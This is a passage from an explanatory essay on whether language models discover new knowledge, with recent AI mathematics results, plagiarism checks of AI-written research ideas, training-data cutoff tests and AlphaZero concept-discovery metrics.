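New Scientist then reported that the system had been able to draw on a paper the team published in 2023, which already described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés replied, in substance, that the pieces had all been published, but in different places, and that the system had put them together. The system did make a connection that no paper contained, but the 2023 paper made that connection easier to make than the publicity implied. Penadés's team had also already noticed the connection and done the experiments that supported it, so the system added nothing to what humanity knew. The case is still good evidence that a model can rediscover a result from published parts.

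The co-scientist also proposed drugs to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring, and in tests at Stanford some of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown tissue. The objection here was that specialists already knew these drugs act against scarring. If so, the experiment confirmed a sensible suggestion that would have surprised few experts.

Anthropic's claim in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system raised a similar difficulty. A group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. This dispute is about what people told the model directly, which outsiders cannot look up, unlike the published paper at issue in Penadés's case. There is no good way to tell how much Claude added without comparing what the group gave it with what it produced.

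### The unit distance problem

The clearest case of a method crossing from one field to another came on 20 May 2026. It concerned a simple question: if n points are placed on a flat surface, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart?

Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős did a little better by shrinking the grid, so that one unit is no longer the gap between neighbours but a longer distance that occurs more often. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². By choosing the distance well, he obtained about

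n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, for some constant C. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, which means that for any fixed δ above zero, every arrangement of enough points has fewer than n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance. Most mathematicians believed him.

According to OpenAI (2026), one of its unreleased models found a counterexample when the company tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, and nobody had trained it specially for mathematics or built a search procedure around it. In outline, the argument goes like this:

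1. Treat each point of Erdős's grid as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if, after rescaling, their difference has absolute value 1. So the aim is to find a set of numbers with many such differences.
2. Replace these numbers with those of a richer system, called a number field. Each field has a degree, which is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. For Erdős's grid the degree is 2.
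3. Take an endless sequence of fields of higher and higher degree, 2f, and use the same prime numbers in all of them. Each field then supplies at least u^f numbers of absolute value 1, where u stays fixed as f grows.
4. Choose n = c^f points, again with c fixed, so that these numbers occur among their differences. Each point has roughly u^f partners, and the total number of pairs is about n × u^f = n^(1 + log u / log c).

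Since u and c don't change, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which Erdős thought impossible. (This leaves out some losses that the real proof has to control.) The gain is small, but any fixed gain contradicts the conjecture. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* puts it at about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, even after Will Sawin of Princeton improved the exponent to 1.014.

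Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They also traced where the parts of the original proof came from.

| Part of the argument | Who already had it |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid, seen as a set of numbers a + bi | people working on the problem |
| Endless sequences of fields that remain usable as the degree grows | number theorists, and coding theorists who had borrowed them |
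| A counting trick for producing suitable numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different problem in number theory |
| Other number fields as a source of counterexamples | a few people, who had not made it work |
| Fixed primes in fields of growing degree, applied to distances in the plane | apparently nobody |

Most of the parts were therefore public, and different people knew them. No known case comes closer to a language model making an unnoticed connection between distant fields that experts have confirmed. The model's written reasoning shows where it made the connection. After a passage about arrangements of enormous degree, the model wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This agrees with the experiments on invented facts, where written reasoning also helped.

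But this was harder than linking A to C through a shared B. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives exactly Erdős's old result whichever field is used, so anyone who tries it has no reason to think that the choice of field matters. The improvement appears only if the field's degree also grows. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample with fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary", since there are many ways to set up such a construction and it often doesn't work.

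### Why people had missed it

Bloom lists four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction. She would have to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth exploring other number fields, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory that supplies the sequences of fields) to see that existing results would complete the argument. If one good mathematician in twenty met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 160,000 would meet all four. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a solution can go unfound even when no single requirement is extraordinary.

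Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, goes further. She believes the nine commentators would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier, asked them for one, and had them spend as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had any particular reason to bring them together. In the terms of epistemic logic, the group had distributed knowledge of most of what the proof needed, but its members had not been asked for a counterexample and had no sign that looking for one was worth their time.

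Her view is hard to test, because a proof looks easier once one has read it, as Tsimerman also warns. Tim Gowers tried to be more exact by imagining the hints an expert would need to find the proof. One is "Look for a counterexample", which Gowers considered valuable because he had never thought to try it. Another generic hint would lead the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to let the degree of the fields grow while using primes of limited size. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. He suspects that the 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a closely related problem, the number of different distances among n points, would have needed a longer list. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he would have expected a proof to need a major new idea.

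Bloom notes that the counterexample introduces no powerful new geometric tools, and every object in it already had a name. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, nevertheless credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible, because making a connection can take ingenuity without requiring a new concept.

The result has also been useful to others. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how quickly sets of numbers grow under addition and multiplication. This partly meets Wolf's standard of opening a new area. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related problems, the one that Guth and Katz had worked on and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. It is too early to say how widely the connection applies.

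Wood complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. The omission matters for classifying the case as well as for giving credit. If a person had left that work out, readers would assume that she hadn't known it and had come up with the ideas independently. They can't assume that about a model that was probably trained on all of it. The proof as a whole was new, but some of the steps that look inventive may have been reproduced from earlier work.

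### More proofs than anyone can read

Since May, results have arrived faster than people can understand them. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten more results on long-standing open problems. In September the research institute Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude retrieval. It consists of 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for Epoch as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, no internet connection, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and a separate program confirms that the proof establishes the statement Epoch set.

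As Epoch AI points out, a model cannot reproduce the solution to an open problem, because there is none to reproduce. By 29 October, people and models had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems in less than three months. Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. The 17 include solutions found outside the benchmark, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, so they don't measure the performance of any one model. A correct Lean proof rules out retrieval of a known solution, but someone still has to read it to find out whether it uses a method from a distant field, because the benchmark doesn't record this.

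A model's proof can be hard for experts to read, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks, roughly, whether the equations that describe the flow of fluids can break down, and a correct answer carries a prize of $1 million. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its model had found a case in which they do. About 10,000 copies of the model had worked for 88 hours, at a cost of perhaps $6–10 million. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians call the 166-page proof almost unreadable but probably correct, because the version written in Lean passes the computer's check. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the proof doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

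Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues have since found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper, so the check covers less than it seemed to. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does represent a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. OpenAI's sources are also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster had been close to a solution with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had used OpenAI's chatbot in the work. He believes that OpenAI knew of their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. The result is probably right, but nobody can say with confidence whether it combines known methods, uses someone else's unpublished one or contains a new idea.

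On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes them as reporting progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate would be about 9% if all the claims are correct. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations.

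Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some manuscripts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard considers the release the beginning of a new era and more important than Navier–Stokes.

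Some of these manuscripts may well contain connections between distant fields. Sorting them would take specialists from both sides of each connection, and most of that work hasn't happened. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, which bears directly on Wolf's essay. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they are very specific or run against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

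OpenAI made three further claims on 26 October. It released a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast any program can solve certain problems. Finally, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of fundamental physics, has a sound mathematical basis, but it is keeping the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. Experts can examine the first two results, but the third can't yet count as evidence because outsiders can't read the proof.

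### What remains of the question

Patel's premise was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds for mathematics. A language model used algebraic number theory to find a counterexample for a geometric problem that had been unsolved for nearly 80 years, and specialists who examined it agree that it works.

Of the three explanations, Cowen's has held up best. Models began to produce discoveries when people gave them long lists of open questions and enough computing time. Daniel Litt, one of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, observes that the best mathematics AI has done on its own came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person picks a few questions out of curiosity. But asking was not enough by itself, because the models of 2023 could not have written these proofs whatever anyone had asked them.

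Wolf's account has held up less well. In Shankar's reading, most of the model's reasoning about unit distances was aimed at refuting a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. Wolf thought obedient students would not do that sort of thing. However, the model did not choose the problem, and nobody has confirmed that a model chose any of the later ones.

The unit distance proof came from a single run of a model, without the daydreaming loop Gwern proposed, so a model evidently doesn't need one if somebody supplies the question. OpenAI's later work is more like his proposal. According to the October figures, the company tried about eleven problems for each one on which it claims progress. That yield is much higher than random pairs of facts could produce, because mathematicians had already judged most of the questions worth asking.

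The cure that Patel imagined has not appeared. In the biological cases, somebody already knew the answer, experts thought it obvious, or the parties disagree about who contributed what. Models may be worse at biology than at mathematics, but the fields also differ. Mathematics has public lists of precise open questions, and a computer can check an answer in hours. No comparable list pairs every drug with every disease it might help, and a plausible pair still needs a trial. A model may already have proposed such a cure to somebody who couldn't test it.

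## How can a new connection be told from a new concept or a borrowed idea?

When a language model makes a claim that looks new, it may have borrowed the idea, made an unnoticed connection or formed a new concept. Four questions help to tell which:

1. Has anybody already stated the claim? If so, it is not new, and the model may have borrowed it.
2. If nobody has, have people stated its parts, in texts that do not cite each other? If so, the claim is probably an unnoticed connection.
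3. Can somebody put the claim in existing terms? If not, it may need a new concept.
4. Does using the claim require learning something that its parts do not teach? If so, it may involve a new concept even though existing words can describe it.

Some claims are not new connections, new concepts or borrowed ideas. If a claim's parts appear in texts that cite each other, it is more likely an ordinary next step that specialists would soon have taken. If nobody has stated the parts, the model may have found the claim by calculation or experiment, or made it up.

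### An invented case

Suppose staff at a hospital ask a model why the emergency department sometimes fills up hours after a busy spell on the wards ends. The model answers that delays travel backwards through a hospital, as jams do along a motorway. A ward that discharges patients late holds up the recovery rooms, which hold up the operating theatres, and so on back to the emergency department. The model calls this "retrograde load" and gives a formula from traffic engineering for how fast the delay moves.

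A search for "retrograde load" finds nothing because the model made up the name. A librarian who tries other words finds a thirty-year-old paper showing that a full ward delays the department before it. The paper does not mention a delay that keeps moving after the ward has recovered, so whether somebody had already stated the claim depends on how much of it has to match.

Traffic engineers have published the formula, and hospital managers have published records of the delays. Neither group cites the other, but both cite the same textbook on queues. One reader might conclude that the two literatures are separate, and another that anyone who knew the textbook could have made the connection.

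"Delays travel backwards through a hospital" states the claim in existing terms, so the new name is only an abbreviation. But almost any idea can be paraphrased in existing terms if the paraphrase can be long enough. Clausius could define entropy using heat and temperature, which physicists already had words for. Relying on the third question alone would therefore exclude many ideas that people regard as new concepts.

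The hospital could test the fourth question with an experiment. It would give one group of managers the traffic paper and the hospital records, and tell them that the two are connected. A second group would get all of this plus the model's explanation. Both groups would then predict which department will fill up next. If they do equally well, the managers didn't need the explanation. If the second group does much better, they learned something from it, but somebody would still have to judge whether that was a new concept or just a clear account of a difficult formula.

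Most people would probably call this claim an unnoticed connection, although its formula is borrowed. They would probably say much the same of the proof about unit distances, since every object in it already had a name.

### Searching for an earlier source

Patent examiners call a search for earlier statements of an idea a prior-art search. It can show that a claim has already been published, but it can't prove that a claim is new. The searchers may have used the wrong words or, as Swanson and Smalheiser conceded, somebody may have had the idea without publishing it.

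Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for earlier sources of research ideas written by models. Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that experts rated such ideas as more novel than ideas written by people, but nobody had asked those experts to look for sources. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that each of 50 documents plagiarised earlier work, and to find that work. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals that Si's software generated using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four were proposals that Si's group had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated system.

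The specialists scored each document for similarity to earlier work, from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). They gave 18 documents a 4 or a 5, and two a 1. The people who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of the 18, or 24% of all the documents. The researchers could not get confirmation for the other six.

Seven of the confirmed documents scored 5, so their ideas were not new. The other five scored 4, which meant that much of the method mixed two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi count both scores as plagiarism, which makes sense in academic publishing. But if nobody had combined those papers before, a document that scored 4 could contain an unnoticed connection as well as failing to cite its sources. The share of documents with nothing new may therefore be closer to 14% than to 24%.

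One proposal that Si's group published as an example shows why such borrowing is hard to spot. It suggested measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. Each step in the proposal had a counterpart in that paper, whose authors confirmed the match. The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed it.

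Software did worse than the specialists. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested whether other tools could catch them:

| Method | Disguised papers caught |
|---|---|
| Language model that sees the original beside the copy | 89% |
| Language model that searches an academic database (GPT-4o) | 68.5% |
| Language model that searches an academic database (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 51.3% |
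| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0 of 36 |
| OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers | 0 of 36 |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. The test was also easy, because each disguised version copied a single paper. A model that combines two papers and rewords both would be harder to catch.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an idea is borrowed even though a search finds no source for it. Suppose half of a model's ideas are borrowed, and a search catches 68.5% of those and raises no false alarms. Of 200 ideas, 100 are borrowed, and the search misses about 32 of them. It also finds nothing for the 100 new ideas, so about 32 of the 132 ideas that pass, or 24%, are still borrowed.

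The specialists' results also have limits. People who have been told to find plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. The specialists did not examine any human-written proposals under the same instructions, so the study cannot show that models borrow more than researchers do. All the documents were about machine learning and came from systems that are now old.

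### Asking a model to anticipate later findings

Another approach is to limit what the model has read. If a model has seen nothing written after a certain date and still states a finding from a later paper, it can't have copied that paper. (Somebody would still have to check that no earlier text contained the finding.)

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind from 17,839 papers in eight fields. For each paper, a language model picked out two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas the later paper had combined. The model being tested reads summaries of the parents and must write the later paper's main insight. Gemini 3 Pro then scores how closely the answer resembles the real insight, from 1 to 10. On a sample of 60 answers, its scores agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students.

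The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 10,000 examples from computational linguistics, and rewarded it for answers that resembled the real insight. The later papers in the training examples all appeared before July 2023, and those in the test examples appeared after it. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, which means its answers were on the right topic but missed the core contribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. After training, the small model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. It also improved in fields it had not trained on, and on examples whose parent papers it had not seen in training.

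This suggests that a model can learn to predict some of what papers do with earlier papers. But the July 2023 cutoff applied only to the extra training. Qwen3-4B and the Gemini models came out in 2025, so their original training text may well have included papers from the test. Comparing the small model with the version that had no extra training is safer than interpreting either score on its own, because both were first trained on the same text.

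As with two-hop questions, the test begins after the material to combine has been chosen, and the model that chose the two papers had read the later paper. As in the tests of literature-based discovery, a good idea gets a low score if it differs from the published one.

### Keeping later text out

A cutoff has to cover every stage of training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) expresses this with two numbers for each test text r. Let p(r) be 1 if r was in the original training data and 0 if it was not, and let q(r) be the same for the later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions. The text has leaked if

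max(p(r), q(r)) = 1,

so one careless stage is enough.

Outsiders know only the training cutoff that a commercial model's company states, not which documents the model was trained on. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) tested for leakage by comparing GPT-4.1's forecasts of research topics for earlier and later periods. The model's top five forecasts included a correct topic 74.4% of the time for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to +8.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no leakage or with a fair amount of it. The periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and the paper does not claim that its test is free of leakage.

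Researchers can also look for leaks in what a model writes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes scanning a model's reasoning for events it should not know about. This requires judgment, since a mention of a future date may refer to something already scheduled. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) uses a stricter rule. An answer counts as leaked only if it contains a name that first appeared after the cutoff and that the model could not have invented independently, so a correct prediction alone does not count.

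This rule is sensible, because otherwise a model that really did predict a discovery would fail the test because its answer was right. But a model also passes if it restates a later method it has memorized in other words, so the rule would not have caught the "resonance graph".

### Models that have read only old books

The most thorough solution is to train a model from scratch on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion adjustable values. They trained it on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library. (Xiaoxi Luo, who led this work, is not the Luo of the BrainBench study.)

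Old books contain some modern text, such as library stamps and catalogue numbers, and Luo and colleagues removed as much of it as they could. Teaching the model to answer questions was harder, because developers usually do this with examples written by people today or by modern models. They used a modern model for some of the questions but took the answers from old books. An answer could use only words from the passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

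They then asked TypewriterLM and similar models about historical events between 1700 and 2025. Under the strict criterion, a correct answer had to give the right year and some accurate information not in the question.

| Model | Last year of training text | Correct, before the cutoff | Correct, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
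| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Correct answers about events after the cutoff are a sign of leakage. Such answers are very rare, but this proves little for the weaker models. TimeCapsuleLLM couldn't answer questions about its own period either, so a leak would probably not have shown up in its answers. Talkie-1930's results are more informative because it has learned much more. Under a looser criterion that ignored the year, 0.9% of its answers about later events were correct, and in another test it correctly named the American president of 1936.

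Luo and colleagues tested whether these models stay within their cutoffs, not whether they can anticipate discoveries. They mention the "Einstein test" as a possible use, which would check whether a model that knows only what Einstein's contemporaries knew could arrive at his theory. A model with a 1913 cutoff is in principle well suited to this, since Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. But TypewriterLM scored only 27.9% on difficult multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would score about 25%, so researchers would learn little if it failed to discover relativity. If a stronger model succeeded, they would first need to check whether its training text accidentally included later physics, such as a book from the 1920s.

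### Tracing an answer to its training text

Such a check means searching the training text for the source of an answer. Luo and colleagues did this for two TypewriterLM answers that contained information about events after 1914, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to volumes of long-running series. The library's records dated these volumes by the year their series began, so later volumes passed a filter meant to keep only books from before 1914.

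They could trace these answers because they had the whole training text and the answers concerned specific, named events. Outsiders do not have the training text of most commercial models. Even with the text, matching words are much easier to find than matching ideas. Gupta and Pruthi cite work that found many word-for-word matches between machine-written poems and text on the web, but such a search would not connect a resonance graph with a weighted adjacency matrix.

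A matching passage also does not prove that the model used it. The direct test is to remove the passage, retrain the model and see whether it still produces the claim. This is usually far too expensive for a large model, which is one reason researchers use small models and invented facts. Removing one passage may change nothing, because many others support the same conclusion. For example, GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris from many documents, none of which stated it.

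Ideally, tracing an unnoticed connection would find a source for each part but none for the whole. Tracing could then help answer the first two questions. It doesn't help much with the third and fourth, because a missing source doesn't show that an idea needed a new concept.

### Measuring new concepts in chess

Researchers have tried to measure whether a chess concept is new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They published a later version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue.

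The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had explored and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

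Here v · z means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in z and adding up the results. The total measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires at least as much of it at every step of the preferred line. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the absolute values makes most of the numbers in v zero, which keeps the concept simple. (The calculation also needs some way to rule out the useless solution in which they are all zero.)

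Schut and colleagues chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to make the concepts less likely to be elementary. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, and two filters removed most of these.

To filter for teachability, the researchers tested whether another player could learn the concept from examples. They collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, it learned the concept more slowly.

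This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues link to the requirement that the student agree with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. The stage may therefore have removed many candidates because no suitable student existed, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

### The novelty score

The other filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from each group of games, ran them through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They first calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it.

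| Stage of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games spanned about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, although the input positions were no more varied. The researchers took this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contained concepts missing from human play, and searched for them in these two layers. It is only a hint because a direction need not correspond to a concept anybody would recognise.

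They then scored each concept vector. Let h₁, h₂, … be the main directions in the activations for human games, and a₁, a₂, … those for AlphaZero's. With k directions from each set, the novelty score is

N(v) = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖².

The first term is the smallest error possible when v is built from the human directions, which is reached by choosing the best values for the βs. The second term is the same error for AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept more accurately than those from human games.

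In an invented three-dimensional example, v = (1, 0, 2). The main directions in human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and those in AlphaZero's games are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). With one direction from each set, the human error is 2² = 4 and AlphaZero's error is 1² = 1, so the score is 3. With two directions from each set, the human error is still 4, because both human directions are zero in the third dimension. AlphaZero's error falls to 0, so the score rises to 4.

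Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

These filters resemble the last two of the four questions. The novelty score replaces "existing terms" with the directions in human games, and the teachability filter replaces the person who has to learn the idea with an earlier version of AlphaZero. These substitutions make both questions measurable but also change them. AlphaZero's own network represents the human games, so the score compares two sets of games as AlphaZero represents them. The score could count an idea as new even if a grandmaster understands it but seldom gets the chance to play it.

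### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are among the strongest players in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. The players first attempted about four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

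| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with these whole-number gains and losses, the ordinary standard error across 13 concepts would be at least 0.32. Even at 0.32, the gain would probably not be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

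The grandmaster experiment also had no control group. The student network had practised on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The four players may have learned only that the answer was usually a strange move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level always look for moves that are not obvious. A second group of grandmasters could have settled the matter, but there are few to recruit.

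One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what is new. In a puzzle from early in a game, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it at once. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, though it looks harmless. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

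Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a combination of strategies that players know from other contexts, which makes it sound like a new connection. They also say that it is not immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common, and that a truly new concept might need a new word. They were looking for what they call superhuman knowledge, which includes both new concepts and new ways of combining old ones. The third question therefore has no clear answer here. As for the fourth question, the grandmaster learned something from the examples, but the study had no control group, so nobody knows exactly what was learned.

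### Why the score does not carry over to language models

The novelty score requires two independent sources of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, even though it learned without human games. AlphaZero and human players therefore reached some of the same ideas independently, so it makes sense to ask where they differ.

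A language model is not independent of human material in this way, because people wrote nearly all the text it first learned from. That text has shaped most of the directions in the model's activations, so running human text through the network is likely to activate them again. A score for detecting directions missing from human material would therefore detect few.

One could instead compare human writing with the model's own text, but the score might then reflect differences in style. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell the titles of machine-written research proposals from those of human papers 94.2% of the time, from their words alone. The machine-written titles were also only about three quarters as varied as the human ones. A novelty score could easily be positive for phrases that the model uses often.

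The score is also badly suited to unnoticed connections. Suppose human papers on the drug give the direction h₁, human papers on the disease give h₂, and the model represents the connection between them as v = h₁ + h₂. The human directions then reconstruct v exactly, so the first error is zero. Subtracting the second error can't give a positive score, so the filter rejects the connection. A network might represent a connection less simply, but the closer the representation is to a sum of known parts, the less new it appears by this measure.

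Chess also has a clear test of which line of play is better. Most questions people ask language models have no such test, so researchers would have no obvious equivalent of the preferred and rejected lines. Mathematics may be an exception, because developers can train models on proofs that a program has checked. Such a model can learn from its own successful attempts, somewhat as AlphaZero did. But it has usually learned from human mathematics first, so researchers would still have to separate what it learned from its own attempts from what it learned from people.

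## Does joining scattered knowledge count as superhuman knowledge?

Joining scattered knowledge usually counts as superhuman knowledge under the definition that Schut and colleagues chose in their work on AlphaZero. They name three possible sources of superhuman ability in a machine: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They set computing power aside and, for simplicity, call the other two "super-human knowledge". A model that draws a new conclusion from two published papers is reasoning in a new way over existing knowledge, so its conclusion would count.

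Schut and colleagues draw human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The part of M outside H, written M − H, is the knowledge found only in the machine. They expect to find new concepts there, as well as new connections between existing concepts. Their best-known example is move 37 in a game of Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

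The line between computing power and new reasoning is not always clear. Suppose a simple program compares every pair of medical papers and reports that drug A may help against disease C. A language model might reach the same hypothesis by detecting a resemblance between two papers. The program relied on computing power, as did early chess engines, which used human ideas but examined far more continuations than a person could. Whether the hypothesis counts as superhuman knowledge would then depend on how the machine found it, which can't be determined from the hypothesis alone.

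The circle H is a bigger problem, because "what humans know" has several meanings. Schut and colleagues used two of them. They checked whether concepts were new by comparing them with many people's games, but tried to teach the concepts to individual grandmasters.

### Which humans?

"Humans" could mean each person taken separately, in which case a claim is superhuman if no individual knows it. It could mean the best team anyone could assemble, in which case a claim is superhuman if the team could not work it out in some set time. Or it could mean humanity's pooled knowledge, in which case a claim is superhuman only if it does not follow from everything people know combined.

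The link between the drug and the disease is an example of an unnoticed connection. Entropy would be an example of a new concept if a machine had formed the idea in 1840, 25 years before Clausius named it.

| Standard | "A may help against C" | Entropy in 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| What each person knows | superhuman | superhuman |
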